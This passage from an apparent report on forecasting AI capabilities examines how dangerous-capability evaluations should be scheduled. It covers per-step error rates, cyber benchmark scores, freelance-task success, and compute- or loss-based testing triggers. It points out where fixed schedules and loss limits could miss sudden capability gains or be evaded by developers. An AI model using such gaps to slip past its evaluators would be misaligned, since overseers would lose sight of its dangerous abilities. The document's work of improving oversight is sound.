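These figures allow a rough check of the product rule on a leading model. If the 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completed 3 attempts in 10 would have a success rate of about 96 per cent per step, including any retries. If it stopped at its first failure, it would complete 18 steps on average. The observed average was 22, and with only ten runs the difference could be due to chance. Someone who knew only the average number of steps could have predicted that complete successes were near.

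*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol and Astra on tasks at four levels of difficulty. The scores show how much of the improvement between the two models was gradual.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol could already do some of the tasks at three of the levels, so Astra's abilities were not entirely new, but the gain in one generation was large. Data from two models isn't enough to tell whether a smooth trend led up to it. Sol also did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, which suggests that the levels don't rank difficulty very well or contain too few tasks.

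Forecasters correctly expected improvement but underestimated its speed. AISI tracks how long human experts take to do the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this task length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that later models surpassed even the second estimate. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth.

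### From 2.5 to 41 per cent of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

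Suppose, for illustration, that each project had 30 equally hard steps. The three scores would then correspond to success rates of about 88, 95 and 97 per cent per step. The share of finished projects rose more than sixteenfold, but the error rate per step would have fallen only about fourfold, from 12 to 3 per cent. The table of successive models shows this kind of change, and a forecaster with good measurements of the steps could have predicted it.

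The index scores can't show whether this happened. They count only projects that match a professional's work, so a design with one flaw scores the same as an empty file. To find out, evaluators would have to grade the failed projects from 2025 and 2026 by how many requirements each one met. If agents in late 2025 already met most requirements, the later rise was largely predictable. If they usually failed at one step, such as opening a certain type of file, fixing that problem could have let them complete many more projects at once.

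### How often to test

Researchers who expect surprises can point to Zhao, Qin and colleagues' split between successful and failed runs, and to the AISI staff who were surprised by how soon models passed a test they had built. On their view, an old result is weak evidence about a new model. Evaluators should test at short, fixed intervals, and again whenever a developer changes the post-training or gives the model new tools.

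Researchers who expect predictable trends can point to Ruan and colleagues' forecasts of abilities that others had called emergent. They would spend most of their effort on frequent component measurements that take few resources, and run full tests, which take many more, when the forecast for a dangerous ability nears a preset level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that some developers' safety frameworks already specify dangerous capabilities in advance, and how and when to test for them.

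Under this second view, evaluators can use the product rule to schedule tests. When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step changes a success rate of x on the whole task to about √x. A rate of 4 per cent rises to about 20 per cent, and a rate of 25 per cent rises to about 50. The rise is never more than 25 percentage points, however many steps the task has. Evaluators who run a full test each time the error rate per step halves should therefore never see a jump from almost nothing to near certainty. If the error rate falls sixfold between tests, the rise can be as much as 58 points.

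That promise depends on a complete list of components, and the two groups disagree on this point. If a model suddenly learns an unlisted component, its score on the whole task can rise by any amount, and measuring the listed components won't reveal it. Only tests of the whole task protect against this, so evaluators have to run some even when the forecast is low. These tests are far more informative when they count completed steps instead of recording only a pass or fail, as AISI's April result shows.

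Short lead times are also a reason to test models during training. Suppose a new model uses four times as much compute as its predecessor and gains an ability only at the end. With the 1.9-fold lead that Snell and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA, the fine-tuning method would give no warning when applied to the predecessor, only when applied to a checkpoint about halfway through the new run. Developers also need to test again after reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss can't account for its effects.

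Testing models at fixed intervals works poorly when the pace of progress changes. AISI first estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every eight months, so an evaluator who wanted to test once per doubling would have chosen that interval. Under AISI's second estimate, task length would have more than tripled between tests. Using compute to trigger tests is no safer, because a rule that required them only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

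Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss only alongside other measures, because developers could get around it. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have a high loss on ordinary text. Several triggers together, such as a fall in loss, a rise in component scores and a new round of post-training, would be harder to miss or evade.

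Regulators usually have no access to checkpoints, so they depend on what developers report or on evaluators inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have, which could let them test models during training as well as before release. Testing Astra itself did give a warning. Before the model's release, OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out cyber capability at its "Critical" level, so it strengthened its safeguards and security controls.

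Such tests can often be run cheaply. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on AISI's network cost a median of $168 each, so 12 of them cost roughly $2,000. Building the tests is probably harder. AISI began its series of harder networks after a model beat the earlier one in April, and by December two models had solved the hardest.
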